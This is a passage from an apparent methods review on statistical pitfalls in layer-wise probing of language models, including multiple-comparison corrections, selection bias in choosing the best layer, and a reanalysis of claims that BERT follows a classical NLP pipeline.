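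The method became common in neuroimaging, where researchers test thousands of voxels (small cubes of brain tissue) and neighbouring voxels have similar signals. *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (Nichols and Holmes, 2002) is a practical guide with software, and credits a 1996 paper by Holmes and others with bringing permutation tests to brain scans. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014) traces the approach to earlier work on electrical recordings of the brain.

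The method works because a set of tests contains at least one false positive exactly when the largest statistic among the true null hypotheses exceeds the threshold. A threshold that the largest statistic exceeds by chance only 5% of the time therefore keeps the family-wise error rate at 5%. Brainder's *Why the maximum statistic?* (2017) notes that the tests need not be independent if the distribution of this maximum comes from permutations.

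For 12 layers that a researcher tested on the same sentences, the procedure could work as follows:

1. For every sentence and every pair of layers, record 1 if only the first layer's probe was right, −1 if only the second's was right, and 0 otherwise.
2. For each pair, calculate *z* = (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*), the signed square root of McNemar's statistic.
3. Flip a coin for each sentence. If it lands tails, reverse the signs of all 66 differences for that sentence. Recalculate the 66 *z* scores and keep only the largest absolute value.
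4. Repeat step 3 many times, for instance 9,999, and add the largest absolute value from the original data to the list.

The corrected p-value for a pair with an observed score of *z_0* is

$$p=\frac{\#\{\text{maxima}\ge |z_0|\}}{N}$$

where *N* is the length of the list, here 10,000. Reversing all the differences for a sentence together preserves the correlations between the pairs. If a coin flip decided the sign separately for each pair, the correlations would disappear and the threshold would be too high. The test assumes that the differences are distributed symmetrically around zero when the layers are equally good. As before, sentences that belong to one group should share a coin flip.

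How much power this preserves depends on how correlated the layers' statistics are. Suppose the researcher tests whether each of 32 layers beats the same baseline, and the 32 statistics have correlations of 0.9. Bonferroni's one-sided threshold is *z* = 2.95, but if no layer beats the baseline, the largest statistic exceeds about 2.2 only 5% of the time. A layer whose true lead is three standard errors would pass the Bonferroni threshold 52% of the time and the lower threshold 78% of the time. If the statistics were independent, the two thresholds would be almost the same.

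Using the largest statistic instead of Bonferroni's correction helps especially when the units are pretraining seeds. A two-sided sign-flip test on *n* checkpoints can't give a p-value below 2/2ⁿ. With Bonferroni's correction for 66 pairs, no difference can be significant at the 0.05 level with fewer than 12 checkpoints. With the largest statistic, six are enough, because flipping a checkpoint's signs flips them for all pairs at once.

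Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, applied the method to the language model Mistral-7B. The study tested whether demographic groups that answer surveys similarly also have similar activations, and searched 1,024 attention heads (components that move information between words) for the best match. Robbani then shuffled the group labels 2,000 times and recorded the best head's correlation each time. The threshold that only 5% of shuffles exceeded ranged from 0.34 to 0.46, depending on which demographic attributes defined the groups. A correlation of 0.4 could therefore arise by chance in such a search, though it would look impressive for a single head. With the real labels, the best head exceeded the threshold for all six combinations of attributes.

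In a second experiment, Robbani replaced one group's activations with another's at each of 32 layers and measured whether the model's answers moved towards those of the second group. The 240 results for each combination came from only 12 pairs of groups, so Robbani tested significance by reversing the signs of all of a pair's results together, across all layers, and trying all 2¹² = 4,096 sign assignments. Treating the 240 results as independent would have made the p-values several times too small.

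To test whether any layer beats chance, the researcher can shuffle the labels and retrain the probes. This takes little time for a probe that minimises squared error, because its predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels. *Excess Separability* estimates that 1,000 shuffles for 24 layers would take seconds on a laptop. Logistic regression has no such shortcut and must be retrained after every shuffle.

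*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) compares the probe at each layer of a 70-billion-parameter model with 200 shuffled runs for that layer. From layer 16 onwards, the probe's real accuracy is higher than in all 200 shuffled runs, which gives the smallest possible p-value, 1/201 or about 0.005. With 200 shuffles, no p-value can be low enough to pass a Bonferroni correction for more than ten layers. If each shuffle used the same labels at every layer, comparing the best real accuracy with the highest accuracy across layers in each shuffle would correct for choosing the best layer, without any more training.

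### Why the best layer looks too good

As with the best of several probe seeds, the highest accuracy among the layers tends to overestimate that layer's true accuracy, even when the layers differ. If 32 layers are equally good and have independent, normally distributed errors, the best score is on average 2.07 standard errors above the true accuracy. For 1,000 test sentences and an accuracy of 85%, this excess is 2.3 percentage points. With 12 layers, it is 1.63 standard errors, so comparing two networks by their best layers favours the one with more layers.

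Correlation between layers' results multiplies this bias by √(1 − *r*). In the earlier tense example, the results for layers 7 and 8 had a correlation of 0.83. If every pair of the 32 layers were this correlated, the best score would be about 1.0 point too high instead of 2.3, which is still about twice the half-point gap between layers 7 and 8.

Real differences reduce the bias further, because the best layer then owes less of its lead to luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives a formula for choosing the best of *K* noisy candidates, which also applies to layers:

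$$\text{average overstatement}=(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores across candidates, *h*² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ_K is the average maximum of *K* standard normal draws (2.07 for 32). If the accuracies of 32 layers have a standard deviation of 2 points and 90% of the variance is real, the highest measured accuracy is about 0.4 points too high. The formula treats the true scores as random draws from a normal distribution, which only roughly describes scores that vary smoothly across layers.

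An ordinary confidence interval for the best layer has the same bias, because it is centred on the inflated score. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) develops an interval that remains valid after the best candidate is selected. It allows any dependence between the candidates and adapts to the amount of selection bias.

### Choosing and scoring on different data

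The simplest remedy is to choose the layer using validation data and report its accuracy on the test set. Any chance advantage the layer had on the validation sentences does not carry over to new ones.

Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured how much the choice matters for six models of the brain's electrical activity. They write *M_s* for the score of a probe at layer *s* and define the selection penalty as

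$$\pi=\max_s M_s^{\text{test}}-M_{\hat s}^{\text{test}},\qquad \hat s=\arg\max_s M_s^{\text{val}}$$

The penalty is the best test score at any layer minus the test score of the layer that did best on validation data. It averaged 0.034 over 36 comparisons and reached 0.191 in one. In 9 of the 36, choosing the layer on validation data reversed the finding that an inner layer beats the output layer. The best test score at any layer can never be below the output layer's score, because the output layer is one of the candidates.

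The penalty also grows when the validation data lead to a poor choice of layer, so it does not measure luck alone. In several of Jeon and colleagues' benchmarks, the validation and test recordings come from different people, and the best layer may differ from person to person.

The effect was smaller in two studies of language models. Acharya and colleagues found that choosing the layer on held-out data lowered accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. They probed 12 evenly spaced layers in every model, so the best layer was chosen from the same number of candidates in deep and shallow models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses one fixed layer, at about 44% of the depth, for each of three models. With the best direction at each layer chosen on one held-out split and scored on another, the fixed layer's AUROC was within 0.006 of the best layer's for every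 model and concept.

With too few data for a separate validation set, the researcher can use nested cross-validation:

1. Divide the sentences into five parts and set one aside.
2. Cross-validate a probe for every layer on the other four parts, and choose the layer with the highest average accuracy.
3. Train a probe on that layer with all four parts, and score it on the part set aside.
4. Repeat with each of the five parts set aside in turn, and average the five scores.

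The average estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the choice of layer. It isn't the accuracy of any one layer, because different rounds may choose different layers. If they do, it's a sign that the data don't identify a clear best layer. Bajwa and Poesio cross-validated only on their training data, kept the two members of each sentence pair together, and then scored the chosen layer on separate evaluation sets.

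Some studies hold out seeds when choosing a layer. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) chooses the layer on two seeds and scores it on the third, then rotates the seeds. This removes the advantage a layer gets from chance variation in the seeds used to choose it. But if all the seeds share the same test items, a layer that happens to do well on those items still has an advantage.

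*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) uses one seed to pick up to five candidate layers for each model, then seven more seeds to choose among them. It scores the chosen layer with new seeds on a separate test split. Nine of the 12 models scored lower on the test split than on validation. Selection bias would produce this pattern, but if each model were independently as likely to score higher as lower, at least nine would still score lower about 7% of the time.

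Validation data can also reduce the number of tests. If a researcher uses it to choose which two layers to compare, she can run a single McNemar test on the test set without correcting for multiple comparisons.

### A peak that moves with the probe seed

An unbiased score for the chosen layer doesn't show that the layer is the best. For example, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* also probed the 32-layer OLMo-3 7B to distinguish moral from neutral sentences. Accuracy peaked at layer 19 midway through pretraining and at layer 10 at the end. By then, many layers had close to 100% accuracy, and the peak layer changed with the probe seed. The study therefore interprets both peaks only as "mid-network".

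Such instability is almost inevitable when accuracy is close to 100%. If 20 layers each have a true accuracy of 99% and the test set has 100 sentences, an average of about seven layers will score 100%, and which layers do so is largely luck.

This weakens a comparison in the same appendix. Changing the activations affected the model's output most at layer 0, ten layers before probe accuracy peaked. The study describes this gap as consistent with the model storing moral information in the middle of the network and using it early, but the gap means little if many layers are tied for the highest accuracy. The appendix presents the result as exploratory.

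The study mainly proposes adding random noise to the activations until the probe's accuracy falls below 60%. The amount of noise needed can distinguish between cases with equal accuracy. Comparing layers this way requires scaling the noise to the size of each layer's activations, because activations grew about eightfold from the early to the late layers of the smaller model in the study.

### A set of layers instead of a peak

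A better summary is the set of layers that could plausibly be the best. To find it, the researcher compares each layer with every other and removes any layer that is significantly worse than another. Only comparisons involving the truly best layer can remove it, and with 12 layers there are 11 of these. Testing each at a one-sided level of 0.05/11 (*z* = 2.61) therefore keeps that layer in the set at least 95% of the time. Correcting for all 66 pairs would be unnecessarily strict.

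The following invented results extend the tense example. Layers 1 to 4 are much worse, and only the comparisons with layer 8 remove any layer here.

| Layer | Accuracy | Sentences that only one of this probe and layer 8's got right | *z* in favour of layer 8 | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81.9% | 85 | 3.80 | No |
| 6 | 83.6% | 60 | 2.32 | Yes |
| 7 | 84.9% | 43 | 0.76 | Yes |
| 8 | 85.4% | – | – | Yes |
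| 9 | 85.1% | 41 | 0.47 | Yes |
| 10 | 84.4% | 52 | 1.39 | Yes |
| 11 | 82.7% | 75 | 3.12 | No |
| 12 | 81.0% | 96 | 4.49 | No |

The results support the conclusion that the best of these fitted probes is in one of layers 6 to 10. Extending this conclusion to new training data or pretraining seeds would require repeating the comparisons across those too.

Published studies often use simpler rules. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) defines a layer as informative if its AUROC exceeds 0.5 by at least 95% as much as the best layer's does. If the best AUROC is 0.90, every layer with at least 0.88 qualifies. The study then uses the earliest informative layer, because later layers generalised less predictably. This rule makes the choice less dependent on tiny differences, but its tolerance is the same for 100 validation examples as for 100,000, so the probability that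 the qualifying layers include the truly best one is unknown.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* reports that the 95% interval at its fixed layer overlaps the best layer's for every model and concept. Overlap alone is weak evidence that two layers perform equally well when they share their test items, but the largest gap between the layers was only 0.006. *From Behavior to Mechanism* reports a peak balanced accuracy of 0.866, but also describes a plateau of 0.83 to 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76, so the exact position of the peak hardly matters.

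### A dead salmon in a random BERT

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "active" regions in its brain, because they had tested many voxels without correcting for multiple comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration on a BERT with random weights. The paper takes the average activations for 300 film-review sentences at each layer and reduces them to principal components, the directions along which they vary most. It then tests whether each component at each layer correlates with the sentiment of the sentence.

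Some correlations had p-values below 0.05, although the network had learned nothing. About five in every 100 such tests should give p-values that low by chance. The paper deliberately omits a correction for multiple tests. According to the paper, these weak correlations would probably not survive the Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

The paper calls this the easy case. The harder one is a probe on a random network that truly beats guessing. No correction for the number of tests removes such a result, since the accuracy really is above chance. The comparison has to be with random networks instead. Appendix A of the paper trains the same probe on *B* randomly reinitialised networks and calculates

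$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{random networks that score at least as high}\}}{B+1}$$

With *B* = 100, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or 0.0099.

For sentiment, every layer of the pretrained BERT was far better than guessing. None differed significantly from the random networks, though the advantage over them grew in the later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks. According to the paper, the other layers still contain part-of-speech information, much of which is already in the word embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.

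A third experiment used a small Pythia model to predict the coordinates of places from their names. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The final layers of the trained model clearly outperformed the random ones.

This test also needs a correction when the claim is about which layers pass, because the appendix tests each layer separately. With 100 random networks, no layer's p-value can be as low as 0.0042, the Bonferroni limit for 12 layers. The largest-statistic method would work here too. Because random networks also score differently at different depths, the analyst would first convert each random network's accuracy at each layer to standard deviations above the random networks' mean for that layer, then keep each network's highest value.

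### Exploratory scans

One argument against correcting for multiple comparisons in a scan over layers is that it reduces statistical power. With Bonferroni's correction for 66 pairs of layers, detecting a given gap 80% of the time takes about 2.3 times as many test sentences as without it. When the goal is to find a promising layer for the next experiment, missing a real difference may be worse than following a false lead, which the next experiment will rule out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses.

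Benjamini and Hochberg reply with the example of screening chemicals for possible drugs, where too many false leads would burden the confirmatory phase. They recommend controlling the false discovery rate, which keeps more power than controlling the family-wise rate. The exemption also ends when a paper presents the result of the scan as a finding. For example, "Tense peaks at layer 8" in an abstract is a claim about the network, even if the scan was exploratory.

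Acharya and colleagues looked for the depth at which the model's response to a question begins to carry more information than the word itself. In one of four analyses, this depth was shallower in larger models (p = 0.0009). That result would remain significant after Holm's correction for four tests, but the other three p-values ranged from 0.07 to 0.31, and the 12 probed layers gave only a coarse measure of depth. The team labelled the result exploratory and did not count it as a finding.

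An exploratory result can be tested properly on new data. Robbani first noticed layer 1 as a possible site of influence on the model's answers while scanning three combinations of demographic attributes. For one of these, race and religion, layer 1 had a p-value of 0.016, which Robbani says is not free of selection. The study later added three more combinations. Because layer 1 had already been chosen, its p-values for those combinations needed no correction for the search over 32 layers.

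## A retested claim: the order of linguistic tasks in BERT's layers

One of the best-known conclusions from layer-wise probing is that BERT works like a traditional language-processing pipeline, handling simple properties of words first, then grammar, then meaning. Two 2019 papers reached this conclusion by different methods. Neither reports repeated probe runs or confidence intervals for its layer-wise results, and a 2022 reanalysis questioned both.

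### Where ten tasks peak

In *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) probed all 12 layers of the released BERT-Base with ten SentEval tasks. The tasks are classed as surface, syntactic or semantic. The probe's input was the vector for the special token that BERT adds to the start of every sentence. The last column of the table lists every layer whose accuracy is within half a point of the best.

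| What the probe predicts | Group | Best layer | Accuracy | Layers within 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Surface | 3 | 96.2% | 2, 3 |
| Which listed word occurs | Surface | 4 | 69.8% | 4 |
| Depth of the syntax tree | Syntactic | 6 | 41.3% | 6 |
| Sequence of main phrases | Syntactic | 7 | 84.1% | 7, 8 |
| Whether two words were swapped | Syntactic | 9 | 87.0% | 9–11 |
| Tense | Semantic | 9 | 90.0% | 5–12 |
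| Number of the subject | Semantic | 6 | 88.1% | 6, 9 |
| Number of the object | Semantic | 7 | 82.2% | 6, 7, 9 |
| Whether a word was replaced | Semantic | 12 | 65.2% | 12 |
| Whether two clauses were swapped | Semantic | 9 | 78.7% | 9, 10 |

Jawahar and colleagues concluded that BERT's bottom layers encode surface information, its middle layers syntactic information and its top layers semantic information. The results on the surface tasks fit this well. Accuracy falls from 69.8% at layer 4 to 42.8% at layer 11 for word content, and from 96.2% at layer 3 to 69.5% at layer 12 for sentence length. These drops are too large to come from the choice of test sentences.

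The other two groups are much harder to tell apart. All three syntactic tasks and four of the five semantic tasks peak between layers 6 and 9. Only the replaced-word task peaks at the top layer, with a clear rise in accuracy from 60.7% at layer 6 to 65.2% at layer 12.

Some of the peaks are also very flat. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, use the example of tense, where accuracy varies by at most 0.3 points across layers 6 to 11, and layers 6 and 11 differ by only 0.1 points. Even a lead of half a point, or 50 of SentEval's 10,000 test sentences, is significant by McNemar's test only if the sentences that exactly one of the two probes gets right make up less than about 6.5% of the test set. The published accuracies don't show that percentage, and correcting for comparisons among many layers would lower the limit.

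Another experiment by Jawahar and colleagues fits the proposed order poorly. They trained probes to predict whether a hidden verb should be singular or plural, a standard test of syntax. Accuracy peaked at layer 8 when up to two nouns of the opposite number stood between subject and verb, and at layer 9 when there were three or four. Both peaks come later than those for subject and object number, which are classed as semantic tasks in SentEval. The comparison is loose, however, because the input here was the vector at the verb's position.

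### Rank correlations from ten tasks

Niu and colleagues tested the order with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation based on pairs of tasks. A pair agrees with the supposed order if the task from the later group also has the later layer. If *C* pairs agree and *D* disagree, then

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{N_g N_\ell}}$$

where *N_g* is the number of pairs from different groups and *N_ℓ* is the number of pairs with different layers.

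The three syntactic and five semantic tasks form 28 pairs, of which 15 combine a syntactic task with a semantic one. Based on the best layers in the table, eight of these 15 pairs agree with the claimed order, three disagree and four are ties. In 23 of the 28 pairs, the two tasks have different best layers, so τ = (8 − 3)/√(15 × 23) = 0.269.

Niu and colleagues also gave each task its own layer, choosing the assignment that maximises the product of the ten accuracies. The last column of this table gives τ when tense and the two number tasks count as syntactic.

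| How each task gets its layer | All ten tasks | Syntactic and semantic tasks | The same eight tasks, relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 0.596 | 0.269 | 0.60 |
| A separate layer for each task | 0.455 | 0.049 | 0.55 |

The correlation weakens sharply without the surface tasks, and Niu and colleagues conclude that only these are distinguishable by layer. But the eight remaining tasks are too few to show that syntactic and semantic tasks have no order. If each task has a different layer, the three syntactic tasks can take 56 possible sets of positions among the eight. The result would be significant at the 5% level only if all three came before, or all three came after, every semantic task (2/56 = 3.6%). Even then, τ would be 0.73 instead of 1, because tasks within a group are not ranked against each other. A real tendency with one or two exceptions would therefore not be significant.

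The result also depends on how the tasks are labeled. In a footnote, Niu and colleagues agree with a reviewer that tense and number are arguably syntactic or morphological. Moving the three tense and number tasks from the semantic to the syntactic group raises τ to 0.60 or 0.55, about as high as with the surface tasks included. But that leaves only two semantic tasks, and even a perfect separation of six tasks from two would have a p-value of 0.07. Ten tasks with debatable labels are too little evidence to confirm or refute the original claim.

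### Centre of gravity and expected layer

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) probed BERT-Large, which has 24 layers, with eight tasks about words or phrases within a sentence. They used two measures that take all the layers into account.

The first is the centre of gravity described earlier, the average layer number in a probe's weighted mixture of layers. If the embeddings count as layer 0, the centre of gravity for BERT-Large is 12 when all layers have equal weight, but also when layers 2 and 22 each have half the weight. A value near the middle therefore doesn't show that the middle layers matter most.

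The expected layer comes from a series of probes, each of which can use one more layer than the last. If the network has *L* layers and *F_τ^(ℓ)* is the score on task τ (a task here, not Kendall's correlation) of the probe that can use layers 0 to ℓ, the gain from layer ℓ is *Δ_τ^(ℓ)* = *F_τ^(ℓ)* − *F_τ^(ℓ−1)*, and the expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these gains:

$$E_\tau=\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\ell\,\Delta_\tau^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Delta_\tau^{(\ell)}}$$

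Suppose a three-layer network scores 80 with the embeddings alone, then 88, 90 and 91 as each layer is added. The gains are 8, 2 and 1, so the expected layer is (8 + 4 + 3)/11 = 1.4.

Tenney and colleagues concluded that BERT represents the steps of the pipeline in the expected order: parts of speech, parsing, named entities, semantic roles (who did what to whom), then coreference. Niu and colleagues numbered all eight tasks in pipeline order and correlated these numbers with the two measures. The Pearson correlation was 0.933 for the expected layer (p < 0.001) but only 0.319 for the centre of gravity (p = 0.44).

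With only eight tasks, both correlations are again imprecise. If the tasks were a random sample, the 95% interval would run from about −0.50 to 0.84 for the correlation of 0.319, and from 0.67 to 0.99 for 0.933. The low value also depends on two tasks that the sequence in Tenney and colleagues' abstract omits: classifying relations between entities, and semantic proto-roles (properties such as whether a participant acted deliberately). Their centres of gravity, 12.8 and 12.7, are lower than those of every other task except parts of speech. Without these two tasks, the correlation rises to about 0.87. The centre of gravity therefore supports the sequence in the abstract fairly well, but not its extension to all eight tasks.

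The expected layer has a different weakness. Niu and colleagues point out that scores often drop, sometimes substantially, when a probe gets access to more layers, although it should do at least as well as before. A drop counts as a negative gain. If the last score in the example were 86 instead of 91, the gains would be 8, 2 and −4, and the expected layer would be (8 + 4 − 12)/6 = 0, which is outside the range of layers being averaged, 1 to 3.

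Random variation in the final probe has an especially large effect, because every other score is in effect compared with it. Rearranging the formula gives

$$E_\tau=\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}\frac{F_\tau^{(L)}-F_\tau^{(\ell)}}{F_\tau^{(L)}-F_\tau^{(0)}}$$

A small error ε in the final score moves the expected layer by about ε(*L* − *E_τ*)/(*F_τ^(L)* − *F_τ^(0)*). For a task with an expected layer of 6 in a 24-layer network and a total gain of 10 points, an error of 0.3 points moves the expected layer by about 0.54. Tasks whose expected layers are several layers apart can stay in the same order despite such errors, but testing a difference of half a layer requires repeated probe runs.

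### Are layer numbers ordinal?

Niu and colleagues also object to averaging layer numbers at all. They argue that layer numbers are ordinal, so layer 8 comes after layer 4 but isn't twice as deep in any meaningful sense.

The objection matters most for tasks whose gains are spread out. Suppose task A gains equally from layers 1 and 9, and task B gains only from layer 6. Their expected layers are 5 and 6, so A appears to come first. Squaring the layer numbers keeps the layers in the same order but changes the averages to 41 and 36, so B comes first. If one task reaches every share of its total gain at an earlier layer than another, no rescaling that preserves the order of the layers can reverse the two tasks. Each layer is a processing step, so an average layer has some meaning, but it is a poor basis for ranking tasks whose gains are widely spread.

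As an alternative that uses only ranks, Niu and colleagues ranked the 24 layers by their gain for each task and correlated the ranks with depth. A high value of Kendall's τ means that the gains come mainly from early layers. It was 0.659 for parts of speech and 0.261 for relations, and across the eight tasks its correlation with pipeline order was −0.793 (p = 0.02). Much of the order therefore survives the objection. (This correlation itself treats the pipeline positions, which are also ordinal, as evenly spaced numbers.)

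Niu and colleagues argue that the later tasks are spread more evenly across the layers, rather than handled deeper in the network. The largest gain for every task comes from one of the first four layers, and for six of the eight tasks, from the first. Because these gains start so low, spreading them more evenly raises the expected layer even if no upper layer specialises in the task. Niu and colleagues measured how far each task's gains depart from an even spread, and this correlated with pipeline order at −0.869. With only eight tasks, the difference between −0.869 and −0.793 is too small to show which explanation is better. They call the pipeline claim "at best, inconclusive", and say the data fit equally well with surface, syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through all the layers.

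### GridLoc's 600 results per task

Niu and colleagues then built a probe called GridLoc, which learns where to look in a grid of words and layers. It processes a sentence in three steps:

1. At each layer, a small recurrent network reads the vectors of all the words and gives each word an attention weight. The weights add up to 1, and the weighted average of the vectors represents the sentence at that layer.
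2. The probe gives each layer an attention weight and averages the layers' sentence vectors in the same way.
3. A classifier predicts the label from the result.

Tenney and colleagues' mixture used the same layer weights for every sentence, whereas GridLoc's weights can differ between sentences. Niu and colleagues trained GridLoc on the ten SentEval tasks with 20 probe seeds and recorded the results after each of 30 epochs (passes through the training data), which gave 600 results per task. For each result, they compared the top-ranked layer with the order of the three task groups. Kendall's τ was 0.503 for all ten tasks and 0.134 for the syntactic and semantic tasks alone.

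They consider this test more robust because it has 600 data points. But the 30 epochs of one run are not independent, so each task has at most 20 independent runs. In the one run whose training they plot, the layer weights did not settle until about epoch 15, so the early epochs may mostly reflect a probe that was still training. The comparison between syntax and semantics also depends on the same eight tasks, however many runs are added.

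Pooling single runs can also hide a consistent order. Suppose the top layer averages 7 for syntactic tasks and 8 for semantic tasks, with a standard deviation of two layers across runs of a task. Averaging over many runs would then order the groups perfectly, but τ over the pooled runs would be only about 0.2. The value of 0.134 therefore shows that the top layer in a single run is weak evidence of whether a task is syntactic or semantic. To find out whether the groups differ on average, an analyst would first average the finished runs for each task.

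The layer weights are unstable across seeds. For the swapped-words task, Niu and colleagues recorded which layer received the most attention for each test sentence. The standard deviation of that layer's number across sentences was 2.16 with seed 0 and 0.78 with seed 1. With seed 0, many sentences had their top weight at layer 12, a spike that was absent with seed 1.

It is also uncertain whether attention shows where information is. Niu and colleagues prefer it to accuracy partly because training doesn't optimise the attention weights directly, so they should not overfit. But training does adjust the parameters that produce the weights to reduce the same classification loss. If several layers carry a property equally well, the probe can attend to any of them without losing accuracy. This is probably true of tense. Its accuracy was almost flat from layer 6 to layer 11, and its top layer varied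 more across sentences than any other task's, with a standard deviation of 2.4 layers. Retraining the probe without the layers it attends to most would show whether its accuracy depends on them.

The weights on words were steadier. For nine of the ten tasks, GridLoc usually attended to the same word at every layer, and the choice made linguistic sense: the verb or its ending for tense, the subject noun for subject number, the conjunction for swapped clauses. For the tenth, tree depth, it attended to different parts of speech at different layers. The layer where a word received the most attention averaged 7.3 for nouns and 3.2 for prepositions and similar words. Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that information from one level of the pipeline can occupy different layers. The reported p-values, below 10⁻³²³, were calculated as if tens of thousands of words were independent, although many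 come from the same sentence and all were run through the same BERT checkpoint. The averages also depend on arithmetic with layer numbers, which Niu and colleagues reject elsewhere.

They used the same version of BERT-Base as Jawahar and colleagues, so the 20 seeds changed only the probe. The results therefore don't show whether a newly pretrained BERT would order the tasks in the same way. There is some reason to expect that it would, since centres of gravity varied little between pretraining seeds in the study of five MultiBERTs described earlier.

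### Twenty-five models

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, extended layer-wise probing to 25 models, from BERT-Base to Qwen2.5-7B. An October 2025 version, *Echoes of BERT*, covered eight English tasks and reported an order much like the one from 2019, with syntax in early layers, semantics and entities in the middle, and discourse late. The published version was narrowed to two properties of single words in six languages. These are lexical identity, meaning which dictionary word a form belongs to ("walk" for "walked"), and inflection, such as tense or number.

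Linear probes could decode inflection throughout the networks, while lexical identity was prominent in the early layers and weakened with depth. Both results match the clearest patterns in the BERT data. Accuracy on word content also fell steeply after the early layers of BERT-Base, and accuracy on tense stayed within half a point of its maximum from layer 5 to layer 12. If inflection is readable at nearly every layer, it isn't useful to ask whether tense belongs to the middle or the top of the network, whether we call tense syntactic or semantic.

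Li and Subramani recommend reporting selectivity alongside accuracy. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task with arbitrary labels, so it is low for a probe that can memorise anything. They found linear probes more selective than probes with hidden layers. Selectivity helps to separate what the network represents from what the probe learned by itself, but it doesn't measure chance variation, and the paper's limitations section doesn't discuss seeds, data splits or repeated pretraining. The paper compares checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B, but these come from a single training run of each model, so they don't show how results vary between runs. A decline with depth that recurs across many model families is unlikely to be an accident of one pretraining seed. It would be much harder to identify the layer where one of these models represents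 inflection best, because the curve is nearly flat.
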